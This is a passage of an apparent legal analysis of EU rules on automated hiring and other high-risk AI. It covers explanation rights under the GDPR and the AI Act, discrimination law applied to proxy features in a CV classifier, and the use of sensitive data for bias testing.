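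Unlike SCHUFA, which was a separate controller with its own data, the company supplying the CV classifier may only process CVs on the employer's instructions. The ruling does not directly cover a recruiter who looks at a score inside the same organisation, but its reasoning suggests that the score's influence matters more than whether a human approved the result. This connects Article 14 of the Act to Article 22 of the GDPR, because a recruiter helps to keep the employer outside Article 22 if they can and do overrule the classifier, but not if they accept nearly every recommendation.

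In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain and how secrecy affects it. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her creditworthiness insufficient. The company behind the assessment told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the information it sent her suggested that she had very good credit. An Austrian court found the company's explanation inadequate, but the authority responsible for enforcing that decision considered it sufficient, so CK went to court again.

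An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed that CK should get the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the result. The CJEU instead held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The complexity of the system does not excuse a failure to explain it. For profiling of this kind, the CJEU suggested that a court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

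The CJEU also held that a controller cannot refuse all information by claiming trade secrecy, though the applicant is not automatically entitled to see everything. The controller must give the allegedly secret material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret. Article 86 of the AI Act has no provision on trade secrets, but a court could reasonably follow the same procedure.

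The two rights overlap only partly. The GDPR can cover an automated decision by a medical device or any other system outside Annex III. Article 86 can cover a decision in which a human played a substantial part, to which Article 22 of the GDPR would probably not apply. If both cover the same decision, Article 86 applies only where the GDPR does not already provide the explanation.

### Reasons from the model or reasons for the decision

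Article 86 covers the system's role and the employer's decision, but it does not mention words, features or weights. This leaves open whether a rejected applicant has a right to know which words lowered her score. On a narrow reading, the employer can describe its procedure and give its main reasons for rejecting her without explaining how the model works internally.

Górski also rejects technical explanations, but because he thinks people deserve more. He writes about consumer credit but draws on the similar language of the GDPR and the AI Act. He argues that companies owe a *justification*, which sets out the facts, the relevant rules and an argument connecting them to the result. Nobody expects a judge to explain a verdict by describing the firing of neurons. A judge also cannot simply report an expert's conclusion, and Górski thinks a bank should not be able to simply report a credit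 score. He also cites studies, some of them his own, in which lawyers were unsure what to make of highlights marking the passages that had most influenced a classifier.

This is a good argument against sending applicants a page of coloured words, but a less convincing one for leaving the model out of the explanation altogether. After seeing the score, a recruiter can write a sensible justification for almost any rejection, including reasons that played no part in it. CK received an account of her score that did not match the assessment the operator had relied on. The words "actually applied" in the CJEU's ruling are valuable because they require the explanation to be true as well as understandable.

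Researchers in explainable AI often start with explanation techniques rather than legal duties. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rate ten techniques and combine the ratings into compliance scores for individual articles of the Act. They warn that these scores do not prove legal compliance. The scores may help an engineer choose a technique, but they cannot show that Article 86 requires one.

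National courts have tended to require only general information. According to Górski, an Amsterdam appeal court required disclosure only of the weights that factors carry across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position. Both rulings interpreted the GDPR before *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and are hard to reconcile with that judgment, in which the CJEU held that the right also covers the result in the individual case. General weights can also mislead, since a model that relies mostly on qualifications across all applicants may still reject one woman because of her career break.

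*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the information given under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. The CJEU gave the GDPR right to an explanation much the same purpose.

The best reading of Article 86 probably lies between the two positions and depends on how the employer used the score. If a recruiter rejected the applicant for lacking a required care qualification and would have done so at any score, the qualification is the main element of the decision, and the employer does not have to say much about the model. If the employer interviews almost nobody below 0.50, the main elements are whatever pushed the score below 0.50, and an explanation that omits them is incomplete. Even then, the applicant does not need a number for every word, but the employer needs reliable evidence from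 inside or around the model to know whether its plain-language explanation is true.

### What the rejected applicant can demand

Suppose that the classifier scored an applicant's CV at 0.46, that a two-year career break lowered the score, and that the employer sent her a standard rejection in December 2026.

She can start by asking for her personal data, whether or not a human made the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU applied the right of access to the credit profile the company had generated. By the same logic, the employer should disclose the 0.46 score and the recommendation as well as its copy of her CV. The employer normally has one month to respond.

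Whether she can also demand reasons under the GDPR depends on what recruiters did with the scores. If they invited 3 of the 400 applicants who scored below 0.50, she can argue that the score effectively decided the matter, much as a low SCHUFA score did. The employer would then have to explain how the classifier arrived at her result and show that it was allowed to automate the decision. Showing this may be difficult, because recruiters can usually read applications by hand and consent from someone who needs a job may not be freely given. If recruiters invited 150 of the 400, Article 22 probably does not apply. She could still see her data, but on the literal reading of Article 111(2) she would have no enforceable right to an explanation under the AI Act.

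Her position would be better if the employer rejected her in 2028 using a classifier launched that year. Article 86 would then cover her even if the recruiter had made a real choice. "Our recruiters use AI to support their work" would not be an adequate answer, and neither would a copy of her CV with the influential words highlighted. A good answer might contain the following:

- The classifier gave her CV 0.46, and the threshold for recommending an interview was 0.50.
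- A recruiter saw the score, read the CV and could have invited her anyway, but followed the recommendation.
- The career break counted most against her. Without it, the score would have been about 0.53.

She could not insist on the source code, the model's weights or other applicants' CVs. Article 86 also gives her no claim against the software company, although the employer depends on that company for most of the answer. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) suggests that providers could supply each explanation with a plain statement of what a reader may conclude from it, and that deployers could base their answers to affected persons on that statement. The employer should secure access to case-by-case explanations in the contract, whatever their format. If the product returns only a score, the employer will find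 it very hard to say truthfully how the career break affected this applicant's chances.

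## Working out what counts as discrimination

The rejected applicant learned that she was denied an interview because of her career break. The AI Act leaves it to other laws to determine whether the employer may count the break against her. The current wording of the bias duty, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 10*, refers to "discrimination prohibited under Union law" but does not define it. The provider must take appropriate measures against the biases it finds, but Article 10 sets no maximum gap between women and men, or between any other groups.

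The rest of the Act does not set one either. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, searched the Act for terms such as "fairness", "bias" and "discrimination" and found that it never defines bias. Annex IV requires the provider to document the metrics it used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", but does not specify a metric or an acceptable result. In July, the European Union reused the phrase about prohibited discrimination in a new article on using sensitive data to detect bias, and again left the phrase undefined.

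Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* that the Act's vagueness about what counts as discrimination creates enough liability risk to deter investment. But a numerical threshold in the Act would not have removed that risk, because a rejected applicant would sue the employer under equality law, which has no such threshold.

### Which grounds count, and where

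The broadest rule is Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. It also names less familiar grounds, including language, social origin, genetic features, political opinion, property and birth. Meding reads the list as closed, although "such as" suggests that the named grounds are examples.

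The Charter prohibits discrimination on many grounds but directly binds few parties. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) explains that it binds the EU's own institutions, and the member states when they implement EU law, including through their courts. Lawyers disagree about how far it binds private companies. According to Meding, it can bind them where more specific EU legislation expresses the same principle.

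For a private employer, the more specific legislation matters most. It consists mainly of four directives, which member states must turn into national law. Van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, counts six protected characteristics across them. Each directive covers only some characteristics and some areas of life, so protection depends on where the classifier is used.

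| Ground | Hiring | Health care | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Directive 2000/43 | Directive 2000/43 | Charter |
| Sex | Directive 2006/54 | Directive 2004/113, on goods and services | Charter |
| Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Directive 2000/78 | Charter | Charter |
| Language, social origin and other Charter grounds | Charter | Charter | Charter |

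"Charter" in the table means that no directive covers that case, so the person has a claim under EU law only if the Charter applies.

The gaps are clearest in health care. If an emergency triage system gives lower priority to patients with Turkish names, Directive 2000/43 applies, because it covers health care as well as work. If the system does the same to patients over 80 or to patients whose notes mention their religion, none of the four directives applies, although Directive 2000/78 would apply to an employer that treated job applicants this way. The provider must still look for these biases, because Article 10 covers biases that affect health or fundamental rights even when no directive prohibits the resulting discrimination.

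No directive protects language as such, and this gap matters especially for text classifiers. A CV screener can easily learn to mark down slightly unidiomatic German. An applicant would then have to argue that the screener puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage.

None of the four directives lists the work of courts among the areas it covers. The Charter applies if a court is implementing EU law, and a court that uses a high-risk system arguably is, because it has duties under the AI Act. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, has a broader rule in Protocol 12 to the European Convention on Human Rights. *Fairness in AI* (2024) quotes the protocol's guarantee that people shall enjoy "any right set forth by law" without discrimination. Several EU countries, including Germany and France, have not ratified the protocol.

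It is also unclear how EU law treats combinations of grounds. A screener might treat women and older applicants well overall but mark down older women. Meding considers it an open question whether the CJEU recognises such intersectional discrimination as a separate category. In *Parris* (2016), the CJEU declined to find discrimination based on age and sexual orientation together where neither ground established it alone.

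The directives set minimum standards, and *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) points out that member states can adopt stricter rules. Article 10 of the Act refers only to Union law, so a provider could meet its bias duty under the Act and still sell a screener that an employer in a stricter country cannot lawfully use.

### A neutral rule and its justification

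To find direct discrimination, a court compares the person's treatment with how someone else "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". Because the test includes "would be", the comparison can be hypothetical, such as how the employer would have treated a man with the same CV. The employer need not have intended to discriminate, and it generally cannot justify direct discrimination outside narrow exceptions such as genuine requirements of the job. The law lets employers justify differences in treatment based on age more easily.

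An employer accused of indirect discrimination has a broader defence. It can justify a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group if the rule has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving that aim are appropriate and necessary.

The standard test for this defence comes from the CJEU's 1986 ruling in *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz*. The German department-store chain Bilka refused its employee Karin Weber von Hartz a company pension because she had not worked full time for 15 years, according to MDWiki's *Bilka-Kaufhaus GmbH v Weber von Hartz*. The CJEU held that excluding part-timers was unlawful if it affected "a far greater number of women than men", unless the employer could justify it on grounds unrelated to sex. Bilka wanted to employ as few part-timers as possible. The CJEU accepted that this aim could justify the exclusion if it met a real business need and the exclusion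 was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. It left the German court to decide whether that was so.

The career break fits this pattern. Suppose 240 of the 1,000 women in the classifier's test set have a break of a year or more, compared with 60 of the 1,000 men. If the classifier marks down every applicant with such a break, the rule is neutral but affects four times as many women as men. The employer might answer that the penalty is meant to ensure that care managers have up-to-date knowledge of care standards, which is a legitimate aim. It would then have to show that the penalty serves this aim and that no less harmful measure, such as asking for a recent training certificate, would achieve it.

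This defence is weaker if the software company trained the classifier on recruiters' past callbacks, because the penalty may reflect only the recruiters' habits. To justify the penalty, the employer needs evidence that people with career breaks manage care homes less well.

### When a proxy counts as the characteristic itself

Most writing on biased algorithms has treated proxies as a matter of indirect discrimination. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2022) argues instead that some common forms of algorithmic bias may be direct discrimination. The label matters greatly because an employer accused of direct discrimination generally cannot defend the result as justified. In *Test-Achats*, the CJEU rejected the use of sex to set insurance premiums even though sex helps predict claims.

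*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) concludes from rulings about human decisions that a developer who deletes the column for sex gains little protection if an exact proxy stays in the data. In *Dekker*, the CJEU treated the rejection of a pregnant applicant as direct sex discrimination because pregnancy is inextricably linked to sex. It has likewise treated marriage as a proxy for sexual orientation where same-sex couples could not marry.

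Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, turn these rulings into two conditions for algorithms:

- **Proxy capacity.** The model contains a criterion that is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic.
- **Proxy use.** The model applies that criterion, and it significantly influences a worse outcome for the person.

It is hard to decide how close the link must be. British courts, which long applied the same EU rules, require an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages belongs to the protected group. The leading British case concerned a swimming pool that was free for people over the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. This was direct discrimination because the only people who lost out were men aged 60 to 64. The CJEU has gone further in *WABE*, where it considered that a workplace ban on conspicuous,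 large-sized signs of belief could discriminate directly on grounds of religion, even though someone might wear a large sign for political reasons.

Weerts and colleagues suggest that a "but for" question explains most of these results: would the criterion have applied to this person but for the protected characteristic? On this approach, a criterion that is only statistically linked to the characteristic is assessed as indirect discrimination. The features of a CV might then be classified as follows.

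| What lowers the score | Link to the protected characteristic | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| Maternity leave | But for her sex, she would not have taken it | Direct |
| "Waitress", if "waiter" would not lower it as much | But for her sex, she would have written "waiter" | Direct |
| A career break | More common among women, but men take them too | Indirect |
| *Fachkraft* | More common in women's CVs, for no obvious reason | Indirect, if the disadvantage is large enough |
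| Being born in Turkey | The CJEU does not equate country of birth with ethnic origin | Probably indirect, if at all |

The last row follows from *Jyske Finans*, in which the CJEU refused to presume that everyone born in a country shares one ethnic origin.

A variable can correlate weakly with a protected characteristic overall even when some of its values identify that characteristic almost exactly. Weerts and colleagues looked for proxies for sex in a US census dataset, using a measure that runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable). A person's relationship to the householder scored only 0.271, although almost everyone in the category "husband" was a man and almost everyone in the category "wife" was a woman. The score was low because the other categories were less closely linked to sex. An assessor who checks only the overall correlation would pass a CV screener that penalises the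 few CVs mentioning maternity leave.

Combinations of words are harder to classify. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that later admitted girls. Attendance alone is weak evidence of an applicant's sex, but an applicant who attended and is over a certain age must be a man. A neural network can combine hundreds of such clues, and it is unclear how complicated a combination a court would accept as a proxy for sex. BigBird's AUC of 0.82 on CVs without names or gendered words shows a strong statistical link between the remaining text and sex, but predictions based on it would still often be wrong. Under the "but for" approach, a penalty based on such a prediction would probably remain indirect rather than direct discrimination.

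A rival theory would narrow direct discrimination further. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, propose that a person discriminates directly when they regard someone's protected characteristic as a factor in favour of treating them badly. They were not writing about algorithms, but a classifier does not regard anything as a reason, and an employer who does not know that maternity leave lowers the score does not regard the protected characteristic as one. Under this theory, most proxy cases would therefore be indirect discrimination, which the employer could try to justify.

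This theory keeps a clear line between the two kinds of discrimination, which would blur if every strong correlation counted as direct discrimination, but it fits the existing rulings less well. The employer in *Dekker* lost even though it was worried about the cost of the applicant's absence and was not hostile to women. The argument of Adams-Prassl and colleagues is therefore fairly strong for maternity leave, but it probably fails for *Fachkraft* and most of the other faint traces in a CV.

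The duty to explain becomes relevant when a classifier uses a proxy. The employer told the applicant in its explanation that she would have passed the threshold without the break. If her CV labelled the break as maternity leave, that statement would be strong evidence of direct discrimination.

### Who has to prove what

Normally the person who sues has to prove the case. A rejected applicant can hardly do that when the employer holds the scores, the other CVs and the software. In *Enderby*, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, the CJEU held that the burden starts with the worker but may shift if she would otherwise have no effective way to enforce equal pay. The four directives now contain a general rule, which works in steps:

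1. The applicant presents facts from which a court may presume discrimination. She does not have to prove that it happened.
2. The court decides whether those facts are enough.
3. If they are, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate, for example by showing that the feature played no role or that the disadvantage was justified.
4. If the employer cannot do so, the applicant wins, even if nobody ever finds out exactly why the classifier scored her as it did.

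The rule does not apply in criminal proceedings, so it would not help a defendant who suspects that a police risk score is biased.

Step 1 is the hardest for someone facing an opaque system, and the CJEU dealt with that problem in *Danfoss* (1989). A Danish company paid individual supplements for mobility, training and seniority. The union could show that men earned more on average in the pay grades of two women it represented, but no woman could find out why she earned less than a man doing the same work. The court ruled that where a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency", a woman only has to show that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees. The employer must then prove that its pay practice is not discriminatory (summary by the Czech government's legal service, Úřad vlády ČR, *Judgment of the Court of 17 October 1989*).

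The CJEU drew partly on an earlier case against France, in which it had condemned an opaque hiring system because the opacity prevented the national court from supervising it at all. The principle is therefore not confined to pay, although a court would still have to extend the *Danfoss* rule on proof to a CV classifier.

*Danfoss* also limits the employer's defence. The employer could justify rewarding mobility if it meant adaptability to different hours and places of work, and if this mattered for the tasks concerned. It could not do so if mobility meant quality of work, because the CJEU found it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. An employer that defends a gap in scores by saying that the classifier measures "suitability" risks having that defence rejected for the same reason. The parallel is imperfect because applicants differ in their qualifications more than colleagues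 doing the same job, but the employer would be much safer if it could name the criteria behind the score.

Length of service was easier to defend, because experience generally helps people do their jobs better. According to Lexnet's *Article 141*, the CJEU later refined this in *Cadman*, so that an employer does not have to justify a seniority system unless the worker can substantiate likely discrimination. The care-home employer could use this to defend a classifier that gives credit for years of experience. It would be a much weaker defence of an extra penalty for the break, since someone with ten years' experience and a two-year break still has ten years' experience.

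*Meister* (2012) concerned an individual applicant with no statistics. Galina Meister, born in Russia in 1961, applied to a German company that had advertised for an experienced software developer. The company rejected her without an interview and would not tell her whether it had hired someone else. WLR Daily's *Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012) reports that the CJEU held that EU law gave her no right to that information. But a court might treat a refusal to grant any access to information as one of the facts from which it presumes discrimination. It would have to consider the refusal together with the other circumstances, such as whether she met the advertised requirements.

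These rulings connect the duty to explain with the ban on discrimination. An employer that cannot or will not explain a score gives the applicant an argument at step 1 and lacks the evidence it needs at step 3, so it could lose even if the classifier was fair. *Algorithms, apps & artificial intelligence 2*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, anticipated that claimants would use *Danfoss* in this way against opaque algorithms. Claimants' position may have improved since *Meister*, because a rejected applicant can now have a right to an explanation under the GDPR or Article 86. A refusal to give information should look worse to a court when the law requires the employer to provide it.

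Under *Danfoss*, however, the applicant needs figures showing that women do worse, as well as proof that the system is opaque, and she sees only her own score. An equality body might help, because it can request the technical documentation, which must include the metrics on discriminatory impacts. The software company's bias tests could then become evidence against its customer.

*Danfoss* applies to systems that are *totally* lacking in transparency, so an employer that supplies a few highlighted words with each rejection could argue that *Danfoss* does not cover its system. If the court agreed but the words had little to do with the score, the applicant would be worse off than with no explanation, because she would lose the *Danfoss* argument and gain nothing she could use. A court should therefore check whether the explanation is accurate before deciding that the system is transparent.

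EU pay law now has a clearer rule. *Equal pay for work of equal value* (Videbaek Munkholm, 2026) describes the new duties the Pay Transparency Directive places on employers. An employer that has not met its main transparency duties under the directive must prove in a pay dispute that it did not discriminate. The AI Act has no equivalent, so an employer that ignores Article 86 faces only the less certain inference from *Meister*.

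### Equality law without a formula

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) argues that EU equality law does not allow all this to be turned into a test that software could run, because judges decide case by case whom to compare, how serious the disadvantage must be and what evidence to accept. The rulings above support this. *Bilka* refers to "a far greater number" of women and *Danfoss* to "a relatively large number" of employees, and neither gives a percentage. For the CV classifier, the choice of whom to compare can change the result. A court could compare all the women with all the men, or only those who hold the required care qualification, and find a gap in one comparison but not in the other.

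The flexibility is partly deliberate. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) describes how the law grew as courts and legislators added new areas, concepts and protected characteristics. A formula fixed in 1976 would not have covered most of these additions.

Teodorescu and colleagues would prefer standard metrics on a public dashboard. But their proposal takes its protected characteristics from American law, which protects workers against age discrimination only from the age of 40. The dashboard would not flag a screener that rejected 25-year-olds for their age, although Directive 2000/78 protects them too. Standard metrics can still help an assessor decide what to investigate. Wachter and colleagues themselves propose a common statistic as evidence for judges, who would still have to interpret it.

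The Act does not replace this case-by-case judgement. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) notes that the Act leaves existing equality and data protection law unaffected, so a CE mark is no defence to a discrimination claim. In Meding's reading, Article 10 deals with the data that goes into a system, and equality law deals with most of its outputs. He thinks the Act directly regulates biased outputs only where a system keeps learning after release and might learn from its own results.

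That division seems too simple, because Article 9 also requires the provider to manage foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, and it cannot document "potentially discriminatory impacts" without looking at outputs. But Meding is right that a provider cannot settle the matter alone, because it may not know how each customer will use the product. For example, a clinic hiring for a technique that changed last year might be able to justify a penalty for career breaks. A care home that retrains every new manager might not, even though it uses the same classifier with the same scores.

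## Checking the training data and obtaining data on protected characteristics

The classifier learned from old CVs and recruiters' past decisions on them to penalise career breaks, although nobody at the software company wrote a rule to do so. The assessor therefore has to examine those CVs and decisions next. Article 10 of the Act sets out what the provider must check in the training data, from which the model learns, the validation data, which the developer uses to compare versions, and the testing data, which show how well the finished system works.

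### A checklist for a collection of texts

Suppose the software company trained the classifier on 40,000 CVs that six care companies received between 2012 and 2022, and labelled each CV by whether the applicant got a callback. The table lists questions about this dataset based on the current wording of Article 10(2) to (4), as the European Commission reproduces it.

| Article 10 | Question | Possible finding |
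|---|---|---|
| 2(b), origin | Who wrote the texts, and why did someone first collect them? | Applicants sent their CVs to get a job, not to train a product |
| 2(c), labelling | Who assigned the labels, and by what rule? | Dozens of recruiters, with no written rule |
| 2(d), assumptions | What are the labels supposed to measure? | A callback stands in for suitability |
| 2(e) and 3, quantity and representativeness | Does the collection contain enough people from every group that will apply? | Few CVs from people who trained abroad |
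| 4, setting | Do the texts come from the same kind of place and job? | Most come from large city homes, but the customer runs small rural ones |
| 2(f), examination for bias | Do the texts or labels put a group at a disadvantage? | Applicants with career breaks got fewer callbacks |
| 2(g), correction | What did the provider change, and did it work? | The provider removed names and did not test again |
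| 2(h), gaps | What is missing, and how can the provider fill the gap? | Nobody knows the applicants' ethnic origin |

Flaws in the training data do not automatically breach the Act. The data must be "sufficiently representative", but they need to be complete and free of errors only "to the best extent possible", and a provider can combine several datasets to meet the standard. The assessor should still ask whom the data represent. Amazon's recruiting tool learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men, which were a poor basis for judging future applicants even if they accurately represented past ones. Van Bekkum doubts that a single system can handle hiring in several countries. A Greek company that rents its system to a Dutch employer may have to adjust it with the employer's help, because even the meaning of "ethnicity" varies between countries.

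The checklist is harder to apply to a classifier built by prompting a language model. Article 10(6) limits these duties to the testing data when a system is developed without training. A company that only writes a prompt does no training, but someone else trained the underlying model, and the Act does not make clear whether the company is responsible for that model's training texts, which it would have little ability to examine. At a minimum, the company needs a test set that would pass the checklist, and it should use its written agreement with the supplier to request information about the training texts.

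### Labels that record old decisions

The recital behind Article 10, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, applies the quality criteria to data sets "including the labels". Labels define which answers count as correct, so the usual accuracy test will not reveal a bias in them.

For example, the old files might cover 100 women and 100 men, all equally suitable, of whom recruiters called back 50 men but only 40 women. Ten women are therefore labelled "no" although the recruiters would have called them if they had been men. A classifier that copies the recruiters' decisions scores 100% in testing. Another recommends the same 50 men and 50 women, including the ten whom the recruiters passed over. Those ten count as mistakes in the test, so the fairer classifier scores 95% and looks worse. Removing gendered words from the CVs would not correct those labels.

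The provider can correct label bias in several ways, each with a drawback. It can have two trained people relabel a sample by a written rule, without seeing names or the original outcome. It can leave out employers or years with a suspicious record, but then it has less data. It could also use later job performance as the label instead of callbacks, which is closer to what the employer wants to know. But performance records exist only for people who were hired, so they don't cover the ten women.

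Article 10 also singles out the danger that outputs "influence inputs for future operations". If the care-home employer uses the score to decide whom to call, and the software company later retrains the classifier on those callbacks, the new training labels will reflect the classifier's earlier scores. The assessor should ask whether any label dates from after the system was introduced.

In **justice**, developers may be tempted to use the court's own decision as the label. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) trained classifiers on 584 of that court's judgments to predict whether it had found a violation. The classifiers were right in 79% of cases on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. The description of the facts was among the most useful parts of the text. But the court writes that description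 as part of the judgment, so it may stress the facts that support its conclusion, as Aletras and colleagues acknowledged. A tool that helps a judge decide a new case would receive the parties' submissions instead, so the 79% is not evidence of how well it would do. For a corpus like this, the assessor needs to know whether each text existed before the decision it is used to predict.

Treating judgments as ground truth also assumes that the courts decided correctly and treated everyone equally. If a court has believed some groups of witnesses less readily than others, a classifier trained on its judgments will learn the same bias. The collection is also incomplete, since cases that settle or fail at the admissibility stage usually leave no judgment on the merits.

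In **health**, the texts themselves can be biased, in which case checking the labels is not enough. *Negative Patient Descriptors* (Sun, Oliwa and colleagues, 2022) analysed 40,113 clinical notes about 18,459 patients at a medical centre in Chicago, looking for words such as "noncompliant" and "resistant" used negatively about the patient. After adjustment for other characteristics, the odds that a patient's record contained at least one such description were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for white patients. The study did not test a classifier, and the figure may not carry over to European hospitals. But a triage system trained on notes like these could learn to give lower priority to new patients whom staff describe as "noncompliant".

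### Why a test needs to know who belongs to which group

All these checks eventually require comparing groups, so the assessor needs to know who belongs to each group. Van Bekkum illustrates this with an invented agency, based on a real Dutch case, that looks for fraud among students receiving grants. Its system uses type of education, age and distance to the parents' home, but not ethnic origin. To find out whether these factors act as proxies for ethnic origin, the agency has to check how well they predict it, separately and together, which requires knowing the origin of at least some students. In the real case, the auditors lacked this information and tested other, unprotected groups instead, which could give only a first impression.

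The GDPR makes some of this information much harder to obtain. It generally prohibits the use of **special categories** of personal data. The notes to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* list these as race or ethnic origin, political views, religion or philosophical convictions, union membership, health, genetic data, sex life and sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify a person. Sex and age are not on the list, so four of the six grounds in the equality directives are special categories, with disability counting as health data.

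The software company can thus record the sex of the 1,000 women and 1,000 men in its test set under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but it needs a specific exception to record their ethnic origin. The GDPR's categories do not match those of equality law exactly, since equality law covers pregnancy under sex, while the GDPR probably treats it as health data.

Testing for bias by sex or age is legally easier than testing for bias by some other protected characteristics, so a provider may run only those tests and conclude that it "found no bias". The assessor should note which groups the test report omits, as well as the results for those it includes.

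Explicit consent is one exception to the prohibition, but it works badly when the person asking for consent has power over the person being asked. Van Bekkum writes that before the AI Act, the GDPR had no exception for correcting bias in AI, and that he knew of none in any national law in Europe.

### What Article 4a allows

The Act originally provided that exception in Article 10(5), for providers of high-risk systems only. In July 2026, the EU replaced that paragraph with a wider version in a new Article 4a. Providers can already rely on Article 4a, more than a year before Article 10 binds them, because the EU wanted them to be able to prepare.

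Article 4a(1) lets the provider of a high-risk system process special categories "exceptionally", and only as far as strictly necessary to find and correct the biases that Article 10 covers. The provider must also meet all six of these conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical limits prevent re-use of the data, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
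3. Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the provider controls and documents that access.
4. The provider does not transmit or transfer the data to other parties or let them access the data in another way.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. The provider's processing records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

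Van Bekkum derives the meaning of "strictly necessary" from the CJEU's data protection rulings, under which a measure is not strictly necessary if a less intrusive one would still contribute effectively to the aim. Collecting data on ethnic origin in case it proves useful would therefore fail the test. A provider should decide in advance which bias it is looking for and what method it will use, and should use a sample if a sample is enough.

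Pseudonymisation, the second condition, usually means replacing names with codes. This does little to protect the identity of someone whose CV is used, because a list of employers and dates can identify them without a name. Keeping the sensitive data separate from the CVs works better. To compare scores between groups, the analyst needs only a table with each applicant's code, group and score.

Article 4a(2) extends the exception to other organisations, which must meet the same standard of necessity and the same six conditions.

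| Who | What the exception covers | Does the Act require the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system, such as the software company | The bias checks in Article 10, on training, validation and testing data | Yes, once Article 10 applies |
| Deployer of a high-risk system, such as the employer | Biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination | No |
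| Provider or deployer of any other AI system or model | The same | No |

Article 4a(2) lets deployers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but its last sentence reads, "This paragraph does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction." Extending this permission to deployers partly fixes a weakness that van Bekkum found in the old version, which did not let them use sensitive data to look for bias in a running system. The care-home employer can now do so, but it may well decide not to, since the results could help a rejected applicant sue.

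Oddly, the provider of a high-risk system is also the only party in the table that cannot use the broader second paragraph of Article 4a. If van Bekkum is right that the bias checks in Article 10 cover only the development data, the software company cannot use Article 4a to investigate how its classifier treats ethnic groups at a customer's workplace. It would depend on the employer's willingness to test.

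The EU's data protection authorities had asked for tighter wording than the Commission proposed, in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. They supported the extension in principle, because undetected bias can harm far more people than testing for it does. But the proposal had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for the rest, and they wanted "strictly necessary" restored. They also asked for examples of other systems that would justify using such data, and for that use to be limited to sufficiently serious risks. They warned that the word "may" left it unclear whether the new provision created a duty.

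The European Union followed much of this advice. It restored the strict necessity requirement throughout, added the sentence about obligations and gave the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences. It did not add an explicit threshold of seriousness, although the exception covers only biases likely to cause the listed harms.

The GDPR requires a general legal basis for any processing of personal data, in addition to an exception for processing special categories. Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible basis for a provider, since Article 10 requires the bias check. An employer deploying the classifier has no such obligation, so it would probably have to rely on its legitimate interest in avoiding discrimination. It would then have to inform applicants and let them object, and if many did, the remaining data might no longer be representative.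 A provider testing before Article 10 applies is in much the same position.

IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that the Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act, which will cover bias detection and could be final by the end of 2026. *AI*, a news item from the privacy campaign group noyb, reports that the member states have backed a proposed amendment to the GDPR that noyb thinks creates large loopholes for AI.

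### Outside auditors and deleted evidence

The fourth condition, the ban on access by other parties, makes independent checking difficult. Buyers and courts will trust an outside auditor more than a company that tests its own product, because the company has an interest in the result. Read literally, however, the condition denies that auditor access to the data. The employer in the example can ask applicants about their origin, but the condition also bars it from passing the answers to the software company, which can retrain the classifier when the employer cannot.

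Van Bekkum reads the condition less strictly. He thinks it rules out data-sharing platforms but allows a provider to receive anonymised data from an organisation that collected them lawfully, such as a national statistics office. He suggests using a trusted third party as an additional safeguard. An auditor who works on the provider's premises and under its instructions is arguably not an "other party" either, but relying on this is risky for a provider until the guidelines or a court confirm it.

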